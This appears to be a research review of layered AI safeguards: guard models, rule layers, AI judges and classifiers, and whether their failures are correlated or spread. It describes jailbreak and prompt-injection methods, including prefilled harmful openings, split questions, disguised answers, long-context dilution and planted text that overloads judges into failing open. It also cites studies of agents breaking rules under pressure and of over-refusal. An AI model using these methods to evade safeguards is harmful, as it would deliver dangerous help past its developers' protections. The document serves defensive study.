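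The extra 23 refusals came from a real interaction between the layers. Luck in a search cannot explain them, because nobody was searching for a wording that worked. The refusal-priming prompt makes every answer more likely to be a refusal, and the aggregator then takes a vote among answers to scrambled prompts, so together they can produce a refusal when neither would alone. One layer can therefore change what another does, which spread also requires. But here both layers were working as designed, and the interaction made the stack stricter.

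The extra layers raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 26% with the guard model alone to 83% with the full stack, while protection against the main attack stayed almost the same. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed built the stack to measure correlations, and they deliberately included pairs of similar layers that a sensible developer would not deploy together.

A developer could reduce refusals of harmless requests by blocking a request only when at least two layers flag it. From the separate test results, the earlier version of the study estimated that requiring two flags would cut these refusals from 52% to 30% but raise attack success from 1% to 19%. Requiring three would cut refusals to 11% and raise attack success to 43%. Most layers missed most attacks, so they seldom provided the second or third flag.

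Choosing layers with their effect on ordinary answers in mind works better. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared combinations of 15 defences and discarded those that most damaged ordinary answers. Across 19 attacks, no single defence was always best, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of answer quality. But the attacks were published methods with a fixed number of attempts, so an attacker searching for ways past the finished combination might succeed more often. Luo and Han also measured quality on ordinary instructions, which wrongly trigger safeguards less often than questions close to a forbidden subject.

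### Rules and AI judges

An AI agent can do harm through its actions as well as its answers, for example by deleting a company's database, so developers check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang collected 1,119 proposed actions to test five checks, which should block 560 of them. One check was a rule layer, a list of 174 text patterns that uses no language model. The other four were AI judges, general chat models that read the action and gave a verdict. They were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models of different sizes.

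Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, the two judges would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they missed the same 5.2%, or 29 actions. The rule layer missed 13.4%, slightly more than either judge, but pairing it with a judge worked much better than pairing the two judges. The rule layer and Opus both missed only seven actions, or 1.3%, very close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. On Yang's scale of equivalent layers, two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and a rule layer with one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1.

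Using a second judge from another company did little to reduce shared misses. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek shared misses with GPT-5.5 and the Claude models about as much as the Claude models did with one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found similar overlap on a labelling task that did not involve harmful actions. Its nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

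Yang repeated the work with other versions of the Claude models. The individual miss rates changed a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. The judges' misses still overlapped heavily with each other and hardly at all with the rules' misses. A developer who upgrades a judge should therefore remeasure its miss rate but not expect it to have different blind spots.

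The evidence that rules and judges are independent is weaker than these figures suggest. Seven joint misses are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang formally tested whether the rules and judges were close to independent, and none of the four pairs passed. The rules also had an advantage on most of the actions, because they came from the same project as the test set. Its developers had tuned the rules on 300 of the actions and added rules after failures on another 630. On the remaining 189, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud computing, the rule layer missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate would let through about half of the dangerous actions that the judge misses.

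The results were similarly concerning on 558 risky commands collected by another team. Every layer missed most of them, and the rule layer's misses overlapped with the judges' far more than before, about midway between the overlap expected from independent misses and complete overlap.

### Why accuracy did not predict what a layer added

Yang left out each of the four judges in turn to make four stacks of three, then counted how many of each stack's misses an added layer would catch. Across the four stacks, the rule layer caught 86 misses and the omitted judge caught 22, counting an action once for each stack that missed it. On their own, the rule layer and the average judge had almost equal miss rates, 13.9% and 13.3%.

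Improving the rule layer did not necessarily improve the stack. Adding a pack of cloud computing rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the pack caught nothing that any of the judge stacks had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own but caught nine of the stacks' misses.

A layer's accuracy counts everything it catches, but the layer improves a stack only by catching what the other layers miss. The cloud rules covered actions that the judges already handled easily. A developer deciding where to spend effort should therefore start from the attacks that got past the current stack, because the layer with the highest miss rate is not always the one most worth improving.

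How an evaluator counts referrals to a human can matter as much. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the dangerous actions to human review, far more than any other layer. Its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches, the best of any judge by a wide margin, but an ordinary 9.8% if they count as misses. Referrals count as misses in the figures of 86 and 22 above, and counting them as catches shrinks the rule layer's lead to 31 against 21. The right choice depends on whether a person is available to review the action before the agent carries it out, and Yang had no data on such reviewers.

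### Shared mechanism or shared difficulty

The two studies agree that developers should not multiply miss rates without testing the layers together. They seem to disagree about whether different kinds of layer can come close to independence. Yang found a pair that did, while Alotaibi and Ahmed found no such pair among the layers that failed often enough to compare. But their nearest equivalent to the rule layer, the character filter, blocked none of the prompts prepared against it in the main attack, so it could not catch any that another layer missed, however different its mechanism.

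The more important difference is that Yang's actions were fixed, whereas an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules would then add no protection, and the joint miss rate would rise from 1.3% to at least 10% if the judge did no better than usual on the rewritten actions. The near-independence of rules and judges is therefore good evidence about accidents and careless misuse, but much weaker evidence about a determined attacker.

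Yang notes that the judges' correlations are similar in size to the 0.30 to 0.75 reported in the earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. The match should not be given too much weight, because searches against different layers in that version shared the same random numbers. Layers that did nothing could therefore face identical attacks, which inflated their correlation. Yang's judges all read the same fixed actions, so the right baseline for their correlations is zero, whereas the later chatbot experiment needs a baseline of 0.620.

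Neither study can establish how much of the overlap comes from a mechanism that layers share and how much from inputs that are hard for any layer. Separating the two requires measuring difficulty independently of the layers under test. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by attack success on the bare model, and it accounted for 71% of the correlation on Vicuna but only 34% on Llama 2. Under the second attack on Vicuna, it accounted for 48%. Yang scored an action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. When the other layers were all judges, difficulty accounted for 54% to 62% of the excess joint misses. Adding the rule layer to the score lowered this to between 32% and 48%.

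That drop reveals a problem with the distinction. The rule layer's misses barely predicted which actions would be hard for the judges, so an action's difficulty depends partly on the kind of layer. If an action is hard for every chat model because they were all trained on similar text, a difficulty score based on other chat models will count the effect of that shared training as part of the action's difficulty, even though this effect is what the researcher wants to detect.

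Yang also checked whether disguised commands fool all the judges in the same way. Two judges missed the disguised commands together less often than the plain ones. But there were at most three joint misses among the disguised commands, too few to rule out a modest effect.

A better experiment would change only the suspected common cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest strengthening the target model's own refusals while keeping the same safeguards around it. If the layers fail together because they all depend on that model, their failures should become less correlated. A developer could address a weakness in one kind of layer by adding a different kind, but requests that are hard for every kind call for a safeguard that does not have to recognise them, such as a limit on how many attempts an account can make.

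## Experiments on spread: can the failure of one safeguard weaken another?

Alotaibi and Ahmed's combined safeguards stopped fewer attacks than tests of each safeguard alone had predicted, but luck in the search could explain the shortfall, so it is not evidence that one safeguard's failure weakened another. Forcing one safeguard to fail and checking whether the others weaken would give better evidence, but researchers have published few experiments of that kind. The closest ones concern guardrails that several AI agents share, filters that depend on how the model writes, and the model's own refusal, where one early lapse can affect everything that follows.

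### Overloading a shared guardrail

Some guardrails are AI judges that check an agent's actions. Many of these judges reason in writing before giving a verdict, and the agent has to wait for that verdict. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, exploited this wait by planting text in material that agents read, such as web pages. The text made the written reasoning of eight guardrail models 13 to 63 times longer.

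In one experiment, four worker agents took turns using the same guardrail, and one of them had read the planted text. Checking that agent took up more than 12 minutes of the guardrail's time. Meanwhile, the other workers waited 113 to 146 seconds for their verdicts, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%. Because the agents shared a queue, trouble with one clearly affected the protection of the others. The other workers' verdicts were still correct, though, so the delay creates a hole only if the system acts before a verdict arrives.

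A safeguard fails open if it lets everything through when it breaks or runs out of time, and fails closed if it blocks everything. An electric door lock that releases in a power cut fails open, which lets people escape a fire. A bank would want its vault to fail closed. An attacker who can overload an AI guardrail can get past it if it fails open, or halt everyone's work if it fails closed.

Zhou and colleagues tried both settings on an agent given ten shopping tasks on a test website. The planted text raised the guardrail's average time per step from 1.3 seconds to 35. When the system allowed any action that the guardrail had not judged within 30 seconds, the guardrail timed out ten times during an 11-step checkout, and the agent entered the payment details and placed the order without review. When the system blocked unjudged actions instead, it stopped 34 of 55 actions, and the agent finished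 three of the ten tasks, compared with five without the attack.

So overload can switch off a guardrail that fails open. This does not establish the domino claim, because the guardrail that failed was the one under attack and no second safeguard became weaker. The order was also part of the assigned task, so the test did not show a harmful action getting through. For the system with four workers, Zhou and colleagues call a bypass "a plausible consequence of fail-open guardrail designs". They also write that an overloaded guardrail in their multi-agent tests eventually passed malicious content it would normally block. They give no figures for this, and the guardrail was again the one under attack.

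A direct test would tie up the shared guardrail through one worker and send a harmful action through another worker that had never seen the planted text. If the guardrail caught the action when idle but let it pass unread when busy, the failure would have spread. Waits of nearly two minutes are far longer than a 30-second limit, which suggests that this would happen in a system that fails open. But if the system cancels overdue checks instead of only ceasing to wait for them, the time limit might also end the long check that was holding up the queue. It is reasonable to infer that failure can spread through a shared guardrail, but nobody has tested this yet. Giving each agent its own queue and computing allowance would remove most of the risk.

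Several checks can also slow down together without one affecting another. Zhou and colleagues tested a desktop agent whose guardrail ran three checks on every action. Planted text raised the total time from 12.4 to 178.6 seconds because all three checks read it. The guardrail normally gave short verdicts, so the researchers had to force it to keep writing past its usual stopping point. A filter that returns only a score has no written reasoning to prolong, so this kind of overload is much less of a threat to the simple filters around a chatbot.

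### Guardrails that depend on the model's behaviour

A filter might also become weaker because the model it guards behaves in a way the filter was not designed for. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests this explanation for a surprising result in a simulated nuclear power plant control room, where one language model played all the operators. An attacker sent messages over up to ten turns, for example while posing as a manager or a supplier, and won if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions. The researchers could switch on ten guardrails, including a rule that two people must approve high-impact actions and a rule that operators must cite a written procedure. They could also add a safety advisor, played by the same model as the operators.

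With the plant running normally and the advisor present, the guardrails cut attack success against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini by 16.7 points but raised it against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 by 9.8 points. Lee and colleagues suggest, as "a plausible mechanism", that the guardrails respond only to recognisable structures, such as a request for an action or a citation of a procedure, and that Claude wrote more of its harmful messages in loose prose, which the guardrails missed.

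This explanation doesn't easily account for the increase. A guardrail that doesn't recognise a message does nothing, so attack success would stay at 33.3% instead of rising to 43.1%. The explanation also fits poorly with the other three conditions with the guardrails switched on.

| Condition | Attack success against GPT-5.4 mini, guardrails off → on | Attack success against Claude Haiku 4.5, guardrails off → on |
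|---|---|---|
| Normal running, advisor present | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal running, no advisor | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Accident, advisor present | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Accident, no advisor | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

Without the advisor, the guardrails had almost the same effect on Claude and GPT. Attack success fell by about five points in normal running and rose by about four to six in the accident. The models differed substantially only when the advisor was present. This suggests that Claude's loose prose was not the problem, since it should have made the guardrails help Claude less than GPT with or without the advisor.

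That points to the advisor. In the logs, Claude as advisor approved many requests from attackers posing as someone in authority, while GPT vetoed the same requests. If Claude's bad advice made the operators more willing to obey, the failure of one safeguard would have weakened another. But such an advisor should make Claude's team less safe in general, and adding the advisor lowered attack success against Claude in three of the four comparisons, by 4.9, 7.5 and 11.1 points. Attack success rose only in the comparison that includes the 43.1% result.

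Chance alone may explain that result. Each condition had about 72 sessions per model, and attacks on Claude succeeded 31 times with the guardrails and 24 times without them. The improvement for GPT, from 13 successful attacks to one, is much harder to attribute to chance. Lee and colleagues warn that the largest effects come from one condition and one random seed. The attacker may also have learned from the guardrails, because the feedback after each turn revealed which layer had blocked a message.

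In this experiment, spread is only a hypothesis. The researchers logged every message, so they could test it by counting how often Claude wrote in loose prose and checking whether the guardrails missed those messages more often. They could also rewrite those messages in a structured form and run the guardrails on both versions.

The benchmark gives firmer evidence about joint failure. The researchers replayed 149 fixed attack sessions against four models, and between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions succeeded against each model. No session succeeded against all four, and 50 succeeded against at least one. The failures look closer to independent than to disjoint, although Lee and colleagues describe them as nearly disjoint. If the models failed independently at those rates, about 55 sessions would succeed against at least one model, and almost certainly none would succeed against all four.

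### Refusal in the first few words

The clearest causal evidence comes from inside a single layer, the model's trained refusal. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. When they supplied the opening of a harmful answer and let the model continue, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. The requests were the same with and without the supplied opening, so the opening caused the later failure.

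The effect also works in the other direction. Versions of Llama 2 and Gemma without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the test requests. Forcing these models to begin their answers with an apology and a refusal cut the figures to 2.1% and 1.0%. Models tend to continue an answer the way it started, with or without safety training.

Qi and colleagues trace the weakness to training. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, because it would be unnatural to start helping and then stop. Later training scores the model's own answers, but by then most of its answers to harmful requests already begin with a refusal, so the model is rarely penalised for continuing a harmful answer.

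Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Suppose an untrained model, given the start of a refusal, already predicts each later token with a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the model's predictions at those positions, which determines how much training can change them, is then smaller than

C√(2ε)

where C is a limit on how strongly the model's raw scores respond to changes in its weights. As ε approaches zero, so does the gradient, and nearly all the learning happens in the first few tokens. Real text is less predictable than this. The measured probabilities were closer to 0.5, so the formula describes a tendency and not a strict limit. In experiments, a short harmful passage inserted into the middle of a refusal could also turn the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusing.

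These experiments show that an early failure can cause a later one, but it is less clear whether anything became weaker. The trained and untrained models made similar predictions after the first few tokens, so the later part of the answer had little protection of its own to lose and was safe mainly because the opening was safe.

### Newer models and the filters behind them

Newer models share this weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that a harmful opening of 25 tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but after a 100-token opening it refused less than 25% of the time.

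*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open models with 23 ways of supplying the opening of the model's answer, using five versions of each. Nearly all of the recent large models answered almost every request in ClearHarm harmfully at least once in the resulting 115 attempts. The most resistant of them, the reasoning model Qwen3-Next Thinking, did so for 75% of the requests. Some models did badly even without a supplied opening. DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests harmfully at least once in 115 plain attempts.

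Developers of closed models can prevent users from writing the start of an answer. Anthropic's documentation says that models without this feature return an error when a user tries it, and Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. This blocks one method of attack but doesn't show that the model's refusal extends any further into its answer. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a related restriction on editing earlier messages in a conversation with the newest Claude models. It is meant to stop competitors from copying the models' reasoning, and users can still edit those messages if they discard that reasoning.

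Training can make refusal less dependent on how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made several common attacks less effective. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) similarly teaches models that reason before answering to override flawed reasoning placed before their own. The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens. But deeper training may only delay the failure. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way refused only about 40% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described safety training in current models as shallow.

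For a stack, it matters more whether the filter behind the model also weakens when the model stops refusing. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma 2 refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of requests. Two separate guard models, Llama Guard 4 and IBM's Granite Guardian, still flagged 91% to 99.6% of the same requests and partial answers.

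The test had no comparison in which the model's refusal held, but the filters missed so few cases that they cannot have become much weaker. The researchers had not disguised the harmful text to fool the filters, so a staged attack could do better. A filter that judges only the finished answer may also act after the user has read it.

Some protection survived even inside the model. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn partway through a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to over 95%. The model could still detect the harm once the marker was inserted, which suggests that failing to refuse at the start had suppressed its ability to refuse but not removed it.

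### From one turn to the next

Early compliance might also carry over from one answer to the next. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that attackers who escalated gradually from innocent to harmful requests succeeded 84% to 94% of the time on average. Starting with an excessive request and retreating to a smaller one after a refusal was among the weakest strategies. We would expect this pattern if complying or refusing once makes a model more likely to do the same again.

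Gradual escalation could work for other reasons, however. A long conversation can make the last request look more innocent, and it gives the attacker more chances to learn from the replies. Escalation was also less successful than impersonating someone in authority in the main NRT-Bench tests. It succeeded in 29.2% of sessions against GPT and 50.3% against Claude, compared with 37.8% and 54.2% for impersonation. Almost all the successful attacks took no more than three turns, which leaves little time for compliance to build up.

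In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the job of a company's purchasing assistant, under a rule that favoured environmentally certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much. They found that pressure from an employee could lead a model that had been following the rule to break it, but could also lead a model that had been breaking the rule to follow it again. An early violation therefore doesn't make later ones inevitable, though it may still make them more likely.

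Breaking a purchasing rule is also very different from helping with a weapon. A cleaner experiment would compare two conversations that end with the same harmful request and differ only in whether the model's previous answer complied or refused. Qi and colleagues did the equivalent within a single answer. Until someone tests this across turns, the carry-over is a reasonable inference, because a model processes its earlier answers the same way it processes the beginning of its current one.

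### One pressure on many guards

Several safeguards can fail under the same pressure without one failure causing another. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful passages in harmless text from Wikipedia and tested 15 guards (13 models, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode). As the input grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of harmful inputs that the guards caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, with drops ranging from 15 to 86 points.

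Most guards judged the harmful inputs to be safe. Some also gave answers without a readable verdict. At the greatest length, WildGuard did this on 40% of inputs and one of Nvidia's guards on 36%. As with a late verdict, a deployed system would let such an input through if it fails open and block it if it fails closed.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues also filled long inputs with copies of the harmful passage instead of harmless text. Detection fell by only 18 points, compared with 51 for the harmless filling. So most of the loss came from dilution, where the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of the text, rather than from length itself. The researchers also examined six guards internally and found that attention to the harmful passage, meaning the weight the model gives it, fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level.

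The researchers tested each guard separately, so none could have weakened another. Even so, a stack of WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 would have appeared to collapse as inputs grew longer. On the shortest inputs, WildGuard alone caught 86.4% of harmful passages, so the stack would have missed at most 13.6%. On the longest, WildGuard caught 0.1% and Llama Guard 4 caught 7.3%, so the stack would have missed at least 92.6%.

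Fixing WildGuard would leave Llama Guard 4 as weak as before, so a developer has to repair each guard separately or remove the common cause. Chen and colleagues removed the common cause by splitting long inputs into chunks and checking each one separately, which improved the average performance of six guards by 22%.

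## Tests of deployed models: what happens when one safeguard is beaten

Researchers can switch off one safeguard in an open model and measure the others, but commercial services rarely allow this. An outside tester sends a request and gets an answer or a refusal, usually without learning which layer was responsible. These tests can still show how hard the whole system is to beat, and whether a jailbreak that works in one harm domain also works in others.

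### Two filters that each saw half of the exchange

Anthropic protects its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, filters that it trains on artificial examples based on a list of rules about what Claude may help with. The first version used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

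In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described two problems uncovered by further red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some attackers broke a harmful question into pieces and scattered them through harmless text. The input filter let the text through, and the model put the question back together. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a filter that checked it without the request.

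These attacks could work even when both filters functioned properly, because the evidence of harm was split between the request and the answer, and each filter checked only one of them. The disguises made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. But the drop varied so much between disguises that Anthropic expected attackers to find ones that reduced performance less.

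Anthropic replaced the input filter with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first, then checks the answer alongside the request, a few tokens at a time, as the model writes it. McKenzie and colleagues worried that text that beat an input filter might also beat this kind of classifier. Anthropic's tests are relevant to that worry because the company built both the old filter and the new classifier from the same small model, Claude Haiku 3.5.

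The red-teamers had to find a single method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as complete as an unguarded model's. The table also covers two later designs that screen exchanges in two stages.

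| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Extra computing (old system = 100) | Real users' queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screen | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage screen with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

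The falling vulnerability rate is weak evidence of steady progress because the counts are very small. At the old system's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance. At that same rate, the final system's test would have turned up one or none about one time in nine. The tests also differed in other ways, including which Claude model the filters protected. Consistent with the falling rate, jailbreaks that answered all eight questions took longer to find. Red-teamers found four against the old filters, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

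The evidence that the final system uses less computing and refuses fewer queries is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. Anthropic estimates that it needs about 1% more computing than an unguarded model. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries, while the original classifiers had refused 0.38%.

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a method that answered all eight questions. This result calls for some caution. No one in Anthropic's bounty programme had found such a method for the earlier two-stage screen either, but experts outside the programme later found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

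### A screen that decides what the stronger check sees

Anthropic's two-stage screen lets a harmful exchange through if the first stage misses it, whereas a stack lets one through only if every layer misses it. The first stage uses little compute. It reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier instead of blocking them. The stronger classifier takes part in the final decision, but it never sees the exchanges that the first stage doesn't flag.

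Suppose the two stages miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful exchanges, and that they fail independently. The share that gets through is then

stack: m₁m₂

screen: m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

If each stage independently misses 10% of harmful exchanges, a stack lets through 1% and a screen lets through 19%. If the stages share weaknesses and miss exactly the same exchanges, both designs let through 10%, which is worse for the stack but better for the screen.

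Developers accept this because running the stronger classifier on everything is expensive. They can also set the first stage to flag exchanges readily, since a false alarm sends the exchange to the stronger classifier instead of causing a refusal. If the first stage misses only 1% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 10% of those it checks, the screen lets through 10.9%, barely more than the 10% the stronger classifier would miss if it checked every exchange.

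In Anthropic's final system, the first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic and was the only classifier that checked the rest.

When the probe escalates an exchange, the system adds its score to the stronger classifier's, giving the probe slightly more weight. An attack that lowers the probe's score therefore makes escalation less likely and also lowers the final score if the exchange is escalated. Anthropic combined the scores because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the probe's scores agreed with a text classifier's less than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. Yang's comparison of rules and AI judges gave a similar result.

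Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its words. This is plausible but not certain, since the simpler probes Alotaibi and Ahmed tried on Vicuna blocked few attack prompts.

In the two-stage screen, failure does spread in the strict sense, from the probe to the stronger classifier, and Anthropic designed it that way. If testers forced the probe to pass every exchange, the stronger classifier would catch nothing, because nothing would reach it. Beating the probe works for only one exchange. The next request faces the probe again, and the probe keeps scoring an answer until the model finishes it, so an attacker has to keep the score low throughout. The model's trained refusal does not depend on the probe. A developer counting a model's layers of protection should therefore count a two-stage screen as one layer, even though it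 contains two classifiers.

Anthropic also links its classifiers to Claude's answers. *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt that steer its answer. If the classifier misses the attempt, Claude answers without those instructions, so its refusal is weaker than it would have been with them, though no weaker than if there were no classifier.

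In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that a well-resourced automated attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 test prompts, depending on the model. Anthropic researchers wrote the paper. Their main recommendation is that safety cases, the arguments developers use to show that a model is safe enough to release, should not assume that a jailbroken model becomes much less capable. Following this recommendation would not make the classifiers harder to evade.

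### The same attacks on four companies' models

Anthropic's figures compare its own systems with one another, while FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compares different companies' systems. The study combined 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A computer picked the techniques at random for 1,000 of these attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose them for the other 500.

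The requests covered five harm domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

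| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert had only half as many attacks, so the raw counts understate the advantage of expertise. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of random attacks and 77% of expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. An automatic grader decided which answers were harmful. People who checked a sample of its decisions found that it had missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failures as successes, so the true totals may be higher.

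The zero success rates against Claude and GPT are impressive, but it is easy to read too much into them. Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, which do not change in response to the target, and left out adaptive ones such as McKenzie and colleagues' staged attack. Even for static attacks, finding no successes in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about three in 1,000. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 of them could work without contradicting the result. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with the leading developers, Davies reported that the team had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, though newer safeguards had made this much harder.

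Timm and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models, Claude and GPT, owe their results to more than a year of work on layered defences. They may well be right, but a test of the whole system cannot confirm it. The two models might also have better-trained refusals, or a single filter that does nearly all the blocking. Outsiders know even less about why the other two failed. In August 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reported that Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards, and that xAI, which then developed Grok, had mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

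A jailbreak of Grok may make Claude's safeguards irrelevant, even though it does not weaken them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that someone refused by one model will probably try another. If the models are about equally capable, attackers can use the one with weaker safeguards instead of defeating the strongest.

### Does one jailbreak open the neighbouring domains?

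If the breakthrough model held for harm domains, a successful attack on the cyber defences would make the chemical or biological ones easier to beat. Timm and colleagues counted how many of the five domains each universal jailbreak worked in. Most jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain, while expert-guided jailbreaks were more likely to work in three or more.

The test design rules out sideways collapse, although this result resembles it. Timm and colleagues sent each attack as a fresh request, with no earlier conversation. They ran the same 1,500 attacks whatever the results, so a success in one domain could not have weakened another. A jailbreak that worked in three domains exploited a weakness that all three already shared. Some techniques helped consistently across models and domains, while others helped in only a few, so an attack built from the broadly effective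 techniques would work more widely.

Grok also provides good evidence that safeguards in one domain can hold when those in others are beaten. The expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, although 385 jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one of the other four domains. In those domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many jailbreaks as its predecessor or more. A jailbreak had to work on 75% of requests to count, so some of the 385 may still have obtained a few biological answers. The test also doesn't show what had changed, which could have been a new filter, better refusal training or something else.

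FAR.AI's announcement says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked across every domain tested, but in the full report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

To test properly for sideways spread, researchers would send the same set of biological requests from two accounts, one that had already obtained harmful cyber answers and one that was new. If the first account got more harmful answers, its earlier success had weakened the biological defence. None of these leaderboard tests made that comparison.

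### Why expertise sharpened known weaknesses

Expert guidance multiplied the number of jailbreaks but barely changed where the models were weak. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains by how often attacks succeeded, once for random attacks and once for expert-guided ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, close to the maximum of 1.

The choice of techniques explains most of this. Random attacks often included techniques that did nothing or made success less likely. The expert left those out and relied on a small group that had worked before. These attacks exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, so the domains that random attacks had beaten occasionally now failed often.

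This supports the breakthrough model's claim that attackers gain by concentrating effort on a weak point. It doesn't support its claim about neighbouring positions, and an attacker using ordinary trial and error would also benefit from dropping what doesn't work.

However, the study's design made new weaknesses hard to find. The expert had to choose from the same 67 techniques as the random search and spread the attacks evenly over the same 23 basic strategies, and did not tailor them to any model. Under those rules, expertise could do little more than exploit the same weaknesses more effectively. An expert free to invent techniques might find different ones, as Anthropic's red-teamers did when they noticed that neither filter saw the whole exchange.

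### Covert tests by the US government

*Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, describes a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of the four platforms. Two platforms gave them information for building and setting off a bomb meant to kill many people, and the other two gave them information for attacking the electricity grid. The investigators got this information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

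After research, surveillance and interviews with experts, the investigators judged the plans feasible. None of the information was new, but the platforms assembled it within hours. GAO says this would otherwise take weeks or months.

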